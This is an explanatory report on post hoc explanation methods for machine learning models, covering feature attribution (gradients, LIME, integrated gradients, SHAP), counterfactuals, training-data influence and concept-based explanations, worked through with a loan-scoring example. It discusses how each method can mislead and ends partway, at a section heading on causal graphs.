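# Feature attribution, counterfactual, influence and concept-based explanations: what each explains, what engineers use it for, and how it fails

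## What an explanation of a model's output can refer to

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's behaviour, computed after training without changing the model. People want such explanations because the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to understand. A bank clerk can follow a small scoring formula printed on one page. A large neural network is also a formula, but it has billions of constants, and a developer with access to all of them still cannot tell by looking why the network labelled a particular scan "diseased".

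Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have built many methods for explaining a model's output. This report covers four families: feature attribution, counterfactual explanation, training-data influence and concept-based explanation. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan might want any of the four, and the answers have little in common.

### A small model and its parts

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two facts, both in units of $10,000:

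score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings − 4

The bank approves the loan when the score is 0 or above. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has saved $10,000 has income 5 and savings 1. Their score is 2.5 + 0.5 − 4 = −1, so the bank denies the loan.

Income and savings are the model's input features. An image classifier's features are pixels, and a language model's are tokens (words or pieces of words). The output is the score, or the decision the bank derives from it.

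The constants 0.5, 0.5 and −4 are the model's parameters. In machine learning, an algorithm sets them using training examples, here the records of past borrowers, each of which pairs a person's income and savings with the outcome of the loan. For each example, a loss measures how far the model's output is from the recorded outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines the trained parameters as the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where zᵢ is the i-th of n training examples and L is the loss.

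A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. The score has one gradient over the inputs and another over the parameters. The gradient over the inputs is (0.5, 0.5), so another $10,000 of income adds half a point, and so does another $10,000 of savings. The gradient over the parameters is (5, 1, 1) for this applicant. Raising the weight on income by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.5, because the applicant's income is 5. Some attribution methods use the gradient over inputs. Influence methods need gradients over parameters, because a training example can affect the model's output only through the parameters it helped to set.

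A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and the numbers that a layer passes on for a given input are its internal activations. The loan model has no internal activations because its formula computes the score directly from the inputs. It has no intermediate stage in which a category such as "financially secure" could appear, so questions about concepts need a bigger model that has such stages.

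### Four questions about one output

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that asking which features contributed makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should have been instead. This reference point is called the baseline, and it can be a single input or the average over many.

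A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would alter the model's decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. The paper's definition holds every other variable constant, and Wachter et al. state that it requires no knowledge of how causes work in the world.

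An explanation can refer to the training examples that shaped the output. Koh and Liang observed that earlier methods explained the predictions of a fixed model without explaining where the model came from. They ask what the prediction would have been if a given example had been absent from the training data. If the bank had never recorded one particular defaulter, training would have produced slightly different weights, and the applicant's score might not be exactly −1.

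An explanation can refer to the human concepts that a model represents and uses. Networks take in pixels and tokens, while people explain things in terms of concepts such as stripes, smiles or job security. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A tester trains a simple classifier to find a direction in a layer's activations that correlates with the concept, then measures whether the output rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. Finding the direction is evidence that the network represents the concept, and a rise in the output is evidence that the network uses it.

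*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes these families in its taxonomy, along with rule-based methods. The kinds of explanation differ mostly in what receives a score, rather than in the mathematics used. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show that researchers apply the same few techniques (perturbing something, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation) to input features, training examples and a network's internal components. Researchers also use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, to score all three.

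The families also differ in the access an investigator needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the relevant terms. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and gradients. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as its training data, code and documentation.

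| Question | Family | What the explanation points to | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs contributed? | Feature attribution | The features of one input, measured against a baseline | Black-box for methods that vary the input; white-box for methods that use gradients |
| Which changed input would alter the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | A second input, usually close to the original | Black-box |
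| Which training examples shaped the output? | Training-data influence | Records in the training set | White-box, plus the training data itself |
| Which human categories does the model represent and use? | Concept-based explanation | Directions in a layer's activations | Activations, usually gradients too, and a probe dataset (examples that define the concept) |

In practice, the access requirements in the last column often limit which methods people can use. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access to deployed systems, while a company's own teams may have full access. With black-box access, an outsider can compute some attributions and search for counterfactuals, but can do very little with influence or concept-based methods. Greater access would not necessarily make all of these methods usable. *Frontier AI Auditing*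 (2026) lists information that companies may open to auditors, including activations, gradients and protected access to weights. For training data, it mentions summaries and documentation, but influence methods need the training examples themselves.

Each family also fails in its own way. Readers mistake attribution scores for causes, a counterfactual may describe a change nobody can make, an influence ranking can miss the responsible data, and the result of a concept test depends on who chose the examples.

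### Two senses of "cause"

The statement "low savings caused the denial" can be read in two ways, and both readings may be true, or only one.

On one reading, the explanation concerns the formula. Changing the savings field from 1 to 3 while leaving income alone raises the score from −1 to 0, so savings is a cause of the output in the sense that editing the input changes the output. Janzing and colleagues explicitly adopt this sense and separate it from causal relations "in the real world outside the computer". They use different symbols for a person's true features and the values entered into the algorithm. A clerk who mistypes the savings figure changes the entered value and the score, but not the applicant's bank balance.

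On the other reading, the sentence is about the applicant's life, where changing one variable can change others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a different loan applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves the loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of what they earn. Then a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant qualifies, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Editing the salary alone gives a required raise of $25,000, two and a half times what the applicant needs.

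The 30% comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes, and can't be derived from the lender's formula. Somebody has to supply those equations from knowledge of the world, because no number of queries to the lender's model would recover them.

An explanation of a prediction also may not explain the attribute being predicted. Bjøru and colleagues note that a model's inputs always cause its prediction but rarely cause the attribute it predicts. For example, the pixels of a photograph cause a classifier to output "smiling", but they did not cause the person to smile. Similarly, a large weight on income describes how the bank scores borrowers, but not whether a higher income would make this borrower more likely to repay.

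Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the distinction exact by defining when a feature does not matter. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, so that f(x) equals some function of the other features alone. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to any value by intervention leaves the distribution of the real outcome unchanged. Statistical association differs from both. Race is functionally irrelevant to a scoring formula that omits it, but approval rates will still differ by race if incomes and savings do. Raskutti and colleagues prove that association and causal effect agree on whether a feature matters when the feature's values come from a randomised experiment, a condition that loan applicants' incomes do not meet.

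### Local and global

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call an explanation local if it covers an individual prediction and global if it covers the model's behaviour in general. For the loan formula, local and global explanations differ little because the same two weights apply to every applicant.

Suppose the bank ignores any income above $100,000, so that the formula uses income or 10, whichever is lower. For an applicant with income 12, a slightly higher or lower salary changes nothing, so the gradient over income is 0. Income is locally irrelevant to this person's score, but it is still relevant to the model because it affects the score of an applicant with income 5. Raskutti and colleagues show that a feature irrelevant to the whole model is irrelevant at every point, but a feature irrelevant at one point, or at a thousand, may matter at the next.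 Anyone who draws a conclusion about the whole model from local explanations is therefore relying on a sample, which may be unrepresentative.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a loan officer tells the applicant, "Our model gives the most weight to savings," when its two weights are equal. The applicant would probably accept this false explanation because it sounds like what a careful lender would do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give a judge. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of it, could mistake that account for the model's actual reasoning.

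Checking whether explanations help people is not a reliable way to detect unfaithful ones, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance will improve, even though the highlights don't explain how the model reached its answer.

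Anyone can check whether an explanation of the loan formula is faithful by reading the weights. This isn't possible for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how these proxies rest on different assumptions and lead to conclusions that vary across tasks and models. A common proxy for attribution is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will prove faithful on every input, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This seems right, although it gives the user more to check.

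### Who uses which explanations

The best recent figures come from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), who studied both the research literature and the people who use the methods in *Position*. For the literature, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three large machine learning conferences. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 11% formally defined what the method was supposed to explain. Concept-based work made up 31% of the papers, feature attribution 18%, and attribution to training data less than 3%.

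In practice, feature attribution was the most used of the four methods. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 70.6% had used it in a recent project, compared with 29.4% for concept-based methods, 26.5% for counterfactuals and 8.8% for training-data attribution. (Respondents could choose several.) Convenience explains part of this, since 52.9% picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. To debug or improve a model was the aim of 52.9%, while 8.8%, or three people, mentioned compliance with regulations.

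The survey had only 34 respondents, of whom 70.6% worked in universities and six in industry, so its figure for compliance is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. About three quarters said the method had helped them significantly or moderately, yet even in this group 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Five had not tested their explanations at all and presumed them correct because they matched expectations, thereby treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

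## Feature attribution: dividing one output among the inputs

Feature attribution is the most used of the four families. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of the output F(x), relative to a baseline x′, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x). For an image, people usually display the attribution scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores.

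The definition leaves the word "contribution" open, and researchers have filled it in dozens of ways. Four methods cover most of the ideas.

### The gradient

The simplest score for a feature is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. In the loan model, this is 0.5 for both features. Some practitioners multiply the gradient by the feature's value. For the applicant with income 5 and savings 1, this gives scores of 2.5 for income and 0.5 for savings.

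A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. When the bank ignores income above $100,000, the gradient for income is 0 for an applicant with income 12, which is correct because a small raise would not change the score. But someone with income 6 and the same savings would score 2 points lower, and the gradient attributes none of that gap to income. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a basic defect. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

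### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME, a method from 2016, approximates the complicated model near one input with a linear model that people can read. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe how it works on text and images. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by removing some of its words, or by replacing patches of the image with the average of the neighbouring pixels. It runs the original model on every copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input. Then it fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

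L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted squared error between g and the original model f, π is the weighting, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

For numerical features, LIME can sample nearby values, and the user has to decide what counts as nearby. In the earlier example, the applicant's income is 12 and the bank ignores income above 10. If the sampled incomes range from 11 to 13, the fitted coefficient for income is 0. If they are spread evenly from 8 to 16 and weighted equally, it is about 0.08. Each is the best-fitting line for its sample, so the user can't tell from the data which neighbourhood is right.

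### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

When α is 0 the model receives the baseline, and when α is 1 it receives the actual input. The integral is the average gradient between these two points, and the formula multiplies it by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

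Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 6, and the actual applicant has an income of 12 and the same savings. The gradient with respect to income is 0.5 until income reaches 10, two thirds of the way along the line, and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying that average by the income difference of 6 gives income a score of 2. This equals the difference between the two applicants' outputs, which the plain gradient doesn't show because it is 0 at the actual applicant's income.

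Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference in output, and they advise developers to check the size of the error every time.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the features as players in a cooperative game who share a payout. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. The change may depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders:

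φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i joins S.

The formula requires a value v(S) for the output when only the features in S are known, but most models can't run with missing inputs. SHAP therefore fills them in with values drawn from the population and averages the outputs.

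Suppose the bank's applicants have an average income of 6 and average savings of 3. Before any of the denied applicant's inputs are revealed, the score starts at the average, 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5. Revealing their income of 5 lowers it by 0.5, to 0, and then revealing their savings of 1 lowers it by 1.0, to −1. In the opposite order, savings takes the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and income takes it to −1, so each input changes the score by the same amount in either order. The Shapley values are −0.5 for income and −1.0 for savings, and they sum to −1.5, the difference between the applicant's score of −1 and the average of 0.5.

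The shortcut for linear models is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Here that gives 0.5 × (5 − 6) and 0.5 × (1 − 3).

Lundberg and Lee's original definition draws the missing values from people who share the known ones, so the savings value would come from people who earn $50,000. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), the most common implementation instead draws from the whole population because it is easier. The two versions can give different scores when features are correlated.

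Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact computation as generally infeasible above about 20 features, except for models built from decision trees, which have a fast exact algorithm. For other models, software samples subsets. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting that favours subsets with almost none or almost all of the features.

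### Completeness and linearity

The SHAP scores for the loan add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, matters most when the output is a quantity, such as an insurance premium, that someone wants to break down into parts.

Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity for models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature. A method is linear if it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. In the loan model, the score for savings must not depend on the applicant's income. Sundararajan and colleagues define linearity more broadly, requiring the attribution for a weighted sum of two models to be the weighted sum of their attributions. A bank that averages the outputs of two models can then average their explanations too.

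| Method | What it compares the input with | Complete? | Linear? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Nothing beyond tiny changes | No | Yes | One gradient |
| LIME | Altered copies of the input | Only with special weights | Yes, unless the penalty drops features | Many runs of the model |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline input | Yes, with a condition on smoothness | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
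| SHAP | Draws from a population | Yes | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ subsets, or a sample of them |

Integrated gradients does not satisfy completeness as widely as its inventors claimed. They said it does so for any model that is differentiable almost everywhere, which Bilodeau and colleagues report to be false in general. The model also needs a gradient at almost every point on the line from baseline to input. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two inputs has no gradient where the inputs are equal, and they are equal at every point on the line from a baseline of (0,0) to an input of (1,1).

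Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores are complete, absent features get 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what replaces an absent feature, and a different replacement gives different scores. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP gives the one correct attribution, though people sometimes read it that way.

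Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, but it can still disagree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because the first input is smaller all along the straight line between (0,0) and (1,3). Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

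### Different models, identical scores

Completeness fixes the total of the scores, but very different models can produce the same scores. Suppose two features are each present (1) or absent (0). One model outputs 1 only if both features are present (AND), and another outputs their average. Both models output 1 at (1,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0).

In the AND model, the first feature to arrive changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. In the averaging model, each feature adds 0.5 whether it arrives first or second, so each also gets 0.5. An OR model, which outputs 1 if either feature is present, gives each feature 0.5 too, because the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds nothing.

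| Model | Shapley values at (1,1) | Output after removing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

So a score of 0.5 does not mean that the output would fall by 0.5 without the feature. It could fall by 1, or not at all. Removing the feature and running the model again would show the actual change.

### How the baseline changes the answer

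Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the AND model, x₁ × x₂, with two baselines. The attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 with the baseline (0,0), and 0 and 1 with (1,0), because only the second feature then has to change. The averaging model's attributions with (1,0) are 0 and 0.5, so this baseline distinguishes two models that have identical attributions with (0,0).

In the loan model, the choice of baseline changes which feature receives the largest attribution. Suppose approved applicants average 8 in income and 2 in savings.

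| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Income's share | Savings' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income or savings (0, 0) | −4 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Average applicant (6, 3) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average approved applicant (8, 2) | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The denied applicant's main weakness is savings when compared with all applicants, and income when compared with approved applicants. Both features count in the applicant's favour when compared with someone with no income or savings. All three rows are correct, but a letter that gives savings as the main reason for the denial is incomplete without the comparison group.

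For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, since it contains no objects. But integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any black pixel in the actual image gets a score of 0, even if the model relies on its being black. This would be a problem when explaining how a model classifies a dark mole on pale skin.

Differences in baseline explain some of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and other settings. This seems right, because analysts who use different baselines are answering different questions.

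### The randomisation check

A saliency map that outlines a bird looks convincing even if the outline played no part in the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map hardly changes as the trained weights are replaced, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

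They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces cleaner pictures but failed. Its maps stayed nearly the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

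With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird was still visible in the maps after several rounds of randomizing the model's weights, even though the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape remains because each score includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is the image itself, so the image stays in the map whatever the weights are. Anyone who judges these maps by eye could therefore mistake the visible shape for evidence of how the model produced its output.

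*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the test to more methods, including a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. On images, every method that did not modify the gradient calculation produced different saliency maps when the weights were scrambled.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that guided backpropagation may have been judged a bad method because of the images used to test it. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same, so similar maps don't prove that the method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct label depends on only part of the image. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only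 one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

Yona and Greenfeld rely on readers comparing example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Still, the experiment shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. However, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, cite a proof that guided backpropagation recovers the input image instead of reflecting the network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues say that the proof holds under certain conditions, particularly random weights, so it doesn't rule out the espresso result.

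A method that fails the check is suspect, but even one whose scores explain nothing can pass. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily. The evidence also has gaps, since Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for LIME or the two main SHAP algorithms, which are among the most widely used methods for tabular data.

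### What engineers use attribution for

Attribution has helped engineers find shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they call for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for questions about numbers. But the word "charles" also counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question, for example in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish.

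They found a different kind of fault in a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to discover that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Someone could confirm this flaw by reading the network's design. The equivalent check for "charles" would be to swap in another name and see whether the prediction changes.

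Neither case shows how often attribution finds such faults, because nobody counted the ones it missed. The practice has still spread. Deng and colleagues list automated debugging and reducing shortcut bias in COVID-19 detectors among its applications.

The same approach can expose a leaked label, a feature that reveals the outcome during training but won't be available when the model is used. Suppose the bank's records include the number of calls from debt collectors. Borrowers get these calls after they default, so a model trained on this column would look very accurate. The column's SHAP scores would be far larger than those of income or savings, and an engineer who knows when the bank records each fact would see the problem.

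Attribution can also help engineers monitor a model in use. Suppose a software update makes the bank's system record everyone's savings as 0. Before the update, the average SHAP score for savings across all applicants was 0, because the baseline was the average applicant. Afterwards it is 0.5 × (0 − 3) = −1.5, while the average for income stays at 0. The bank now knows which field to investigate, though it can't tell from the scores alone whether the field is broken or savings have suddenly fallen. The bank must also keep the old baseline, because recalculating it from the new applicants would return the average score for savings to 0 and hide the change.

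With language models, the features are parts of the prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system and found that the German "Morgen" was attributed mostly to the English "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 points on the line because the network was far from linear. In longer prompts, single tokens are often too small to be informative, so a developer can treat whole passages as features. The developer deletes different combinations of passages and measures how probable the model's original answer remains. Computing exact Shapley values takes 8 runs for three passages and more than a million for 20.

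Documents often repeat each other, which makes these scores easy to misread. If two passages both state a shop's refund policy and the model needs only one of them, it behaves like the OR model. Each passage scores 0.5, and deleting either one doesn't change the answer. If the answer requires a fact from each passage, the model behaves like AND. Each passage still scores 0.5, but deleting either one leaves the model unable to answer.

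Some developers instead look at attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token in a language model draws on the others. This takes little extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that tokens also affect the output by other routes, and Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention patterns led to nearly identical predictions. Deleting the passage and running the model again is a more direct test.

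## Why a feature's score is not its causal effect

In the loan model, a feature's SHAP score predicts how changing that feature would change the output. The denied applicant's savings scored −1.0 against the average applicant, and entering the average savings of 3 instead of 1 raises the output by exactly 1.0. In other models, a feature can score high even though changing it would not change the outcome.

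The inference works here because the formula is linear and the two fields can vary separately. In general, it works only if the model uses the feature and the score's sign and size match how the output changes when the feature changes. A broader claim about which features matter also requires that retraining the model would produce a similar score. If "outcome" means something that happens in the applicant's life, changing the feature in the world must also have the same effect as editing it on the form.

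### Correlated inputs

Suppose the bank's form records income twice, in dollars (x₁) and in euros (x₂), both rescaled so that the average is 0. The model outputs x₁. For an applicant at (1, 1), the output is 1 above average, and the scores have to divide that 1 between the two fields.

SHAP's two ways of filling in missing inputs now give different scores. Marginal Shapley values fill them in from the whole population, so revealing x₂ = 1 leaves the expected output at 0. Revealing x₂ adds nothing in either order, and the scores are (1, 0). Conditional Shapley values fill them in only from people who match the known inputs. Everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and x₁ then adds nothing. If x₁ is revealed first, it adds the whole 1 and x₂ adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives scores of (0.5, 0.5), even though the model never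 uses x₂.

The unused feature can get a nonzero conditional score even if it is only correlated with the used feature rather than an exact copy of it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for linear models with two features. Under that formula, this applicant's conditional score for the unused feature is half the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a score of 0.4.

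Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right, and that the common software is therefore better than the conditional theory it was meant to approximate. An investigator can find out how the x₂ field affects the output by setting that field and leaving the others unchanged. This breaks the link between the fields, so x₁ should keep its ordinary distribution. Conditioning on x₂ also shifts x₁, so x₂'s score includes the effect of that shift. The argument assumes no causal knowledge except that a model's inputs cause its output.

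Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Shapley's axioms require that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, but they apply to the value function v(S), and conditioning makes v depend on x₂ even when the model doesn't. Rozenfeld adds that the conditional scores for two features are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, that x₁ causes x₂ and that x₂ causes x₁. For the two income fields, the scores being averaged are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rozenfeld objects that this treats a correlation as causation in both directions.

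Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict defaults on a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by each type of value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in rank order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model equals the change in the model's output when that feature is replaced with its average.

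In their other experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, and ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than the other ranking did. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values give the dropped genes non-zero scores, and a biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to know about those genes too.

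### Impossible applicants

Marginal values also have a defect, which is that they rely on applicants who can't exist. To value x₂ alone, the calculation combines this applicant's income in euros with other people's incomes in dollars. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find the same problem in many methods that shuffle data, including SHAP, and give retired children as an example. These impossible cases do no harm if the model simply outputs x₁. But *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling misleads when features are correlated and the model is flexible, because such models can behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike their training data.

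Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often marginal Shapley values give wrong explanations. They generated data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that identified every outlier, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five highest scores. With marginal values, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The marginal calculation had created new outliers by mixing values from different points. Conditional values produced far fewer errors.

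The task suits conditional values because its outliers are points that break a correlation, but anyone explaining a fraud detector could face a similar situation.

*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows how arbitrary marginal scores can become. Suppose x₁ follows a bell curve centered on 0, and x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. A decision tree and a linear formula with an interaction term can agree on every possible input, with the output rising at slope 1 when x₁ is negative and slope 2 when it is positive. They differ only on impossible inputs, such as a negative x₁ with x₂ = 1, where the formula extends its straight lines and the tree stays flat. Yet at x₁ = −1, Rozenfeld's equations give x₂ a score of about 0.05 for the formula and −0.65 for the tree.

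A developer could exploit this gap to hide a model's behaviour. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. Conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero may accurately describe the formula, which can ignore the sex field and still pick up the same information from other fields, but it does not show that the predictions stopped differing by sex.

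Some researchers have tried to keep the inputs realistic without giving unused features credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts Janzing-style interventions to realistic inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict, so their score measures the model's reliance on that part alone. In the income example, x₁ would get an importance of 0 even though the model uses only x₁, because x₂ already contains all of x₁'s information.

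### When the sign misleads

A model can use a feature correctly and still give it a score whose sign misleads people about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their example,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who ate nothing, and also of a healthy person with a carbohydrate intake of 100. For a given reading, a good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes when the patient ate more. Carbohydrates get negative Shapley values at high intakes, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

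Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in this example. Because both raise the glucose reading, they become associated once it is known, which statisticians call collider bias.

The best predictor here depends on glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates. If a nurse adds 10 to the carbohydrate field, that quantity falls by 4, which lowers the predicted risk. If the patient eats 10 more units, glucose also rises by 4, and the prediction stays the same. The negative score for carbohydrates therefore correctly describes the effect of editing the field, but not the effect of eating more carbohydrates.

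Martin and Haufe found a similar reversal in simulated data with body mass index (BMI), glucose and average blood sugar as features. High BMI received negative Shapley values, even though high BMI alone was associated with a higher risk of diabetes. Their remedy, cc-Shapley, scores each feature while setting the others by intervention instead of observing them. Intervening on glucose cuts its connection to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates score 0. These values describe how the features relate to diabetes, not how a particular model computes its output.

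### Adding a causal graph

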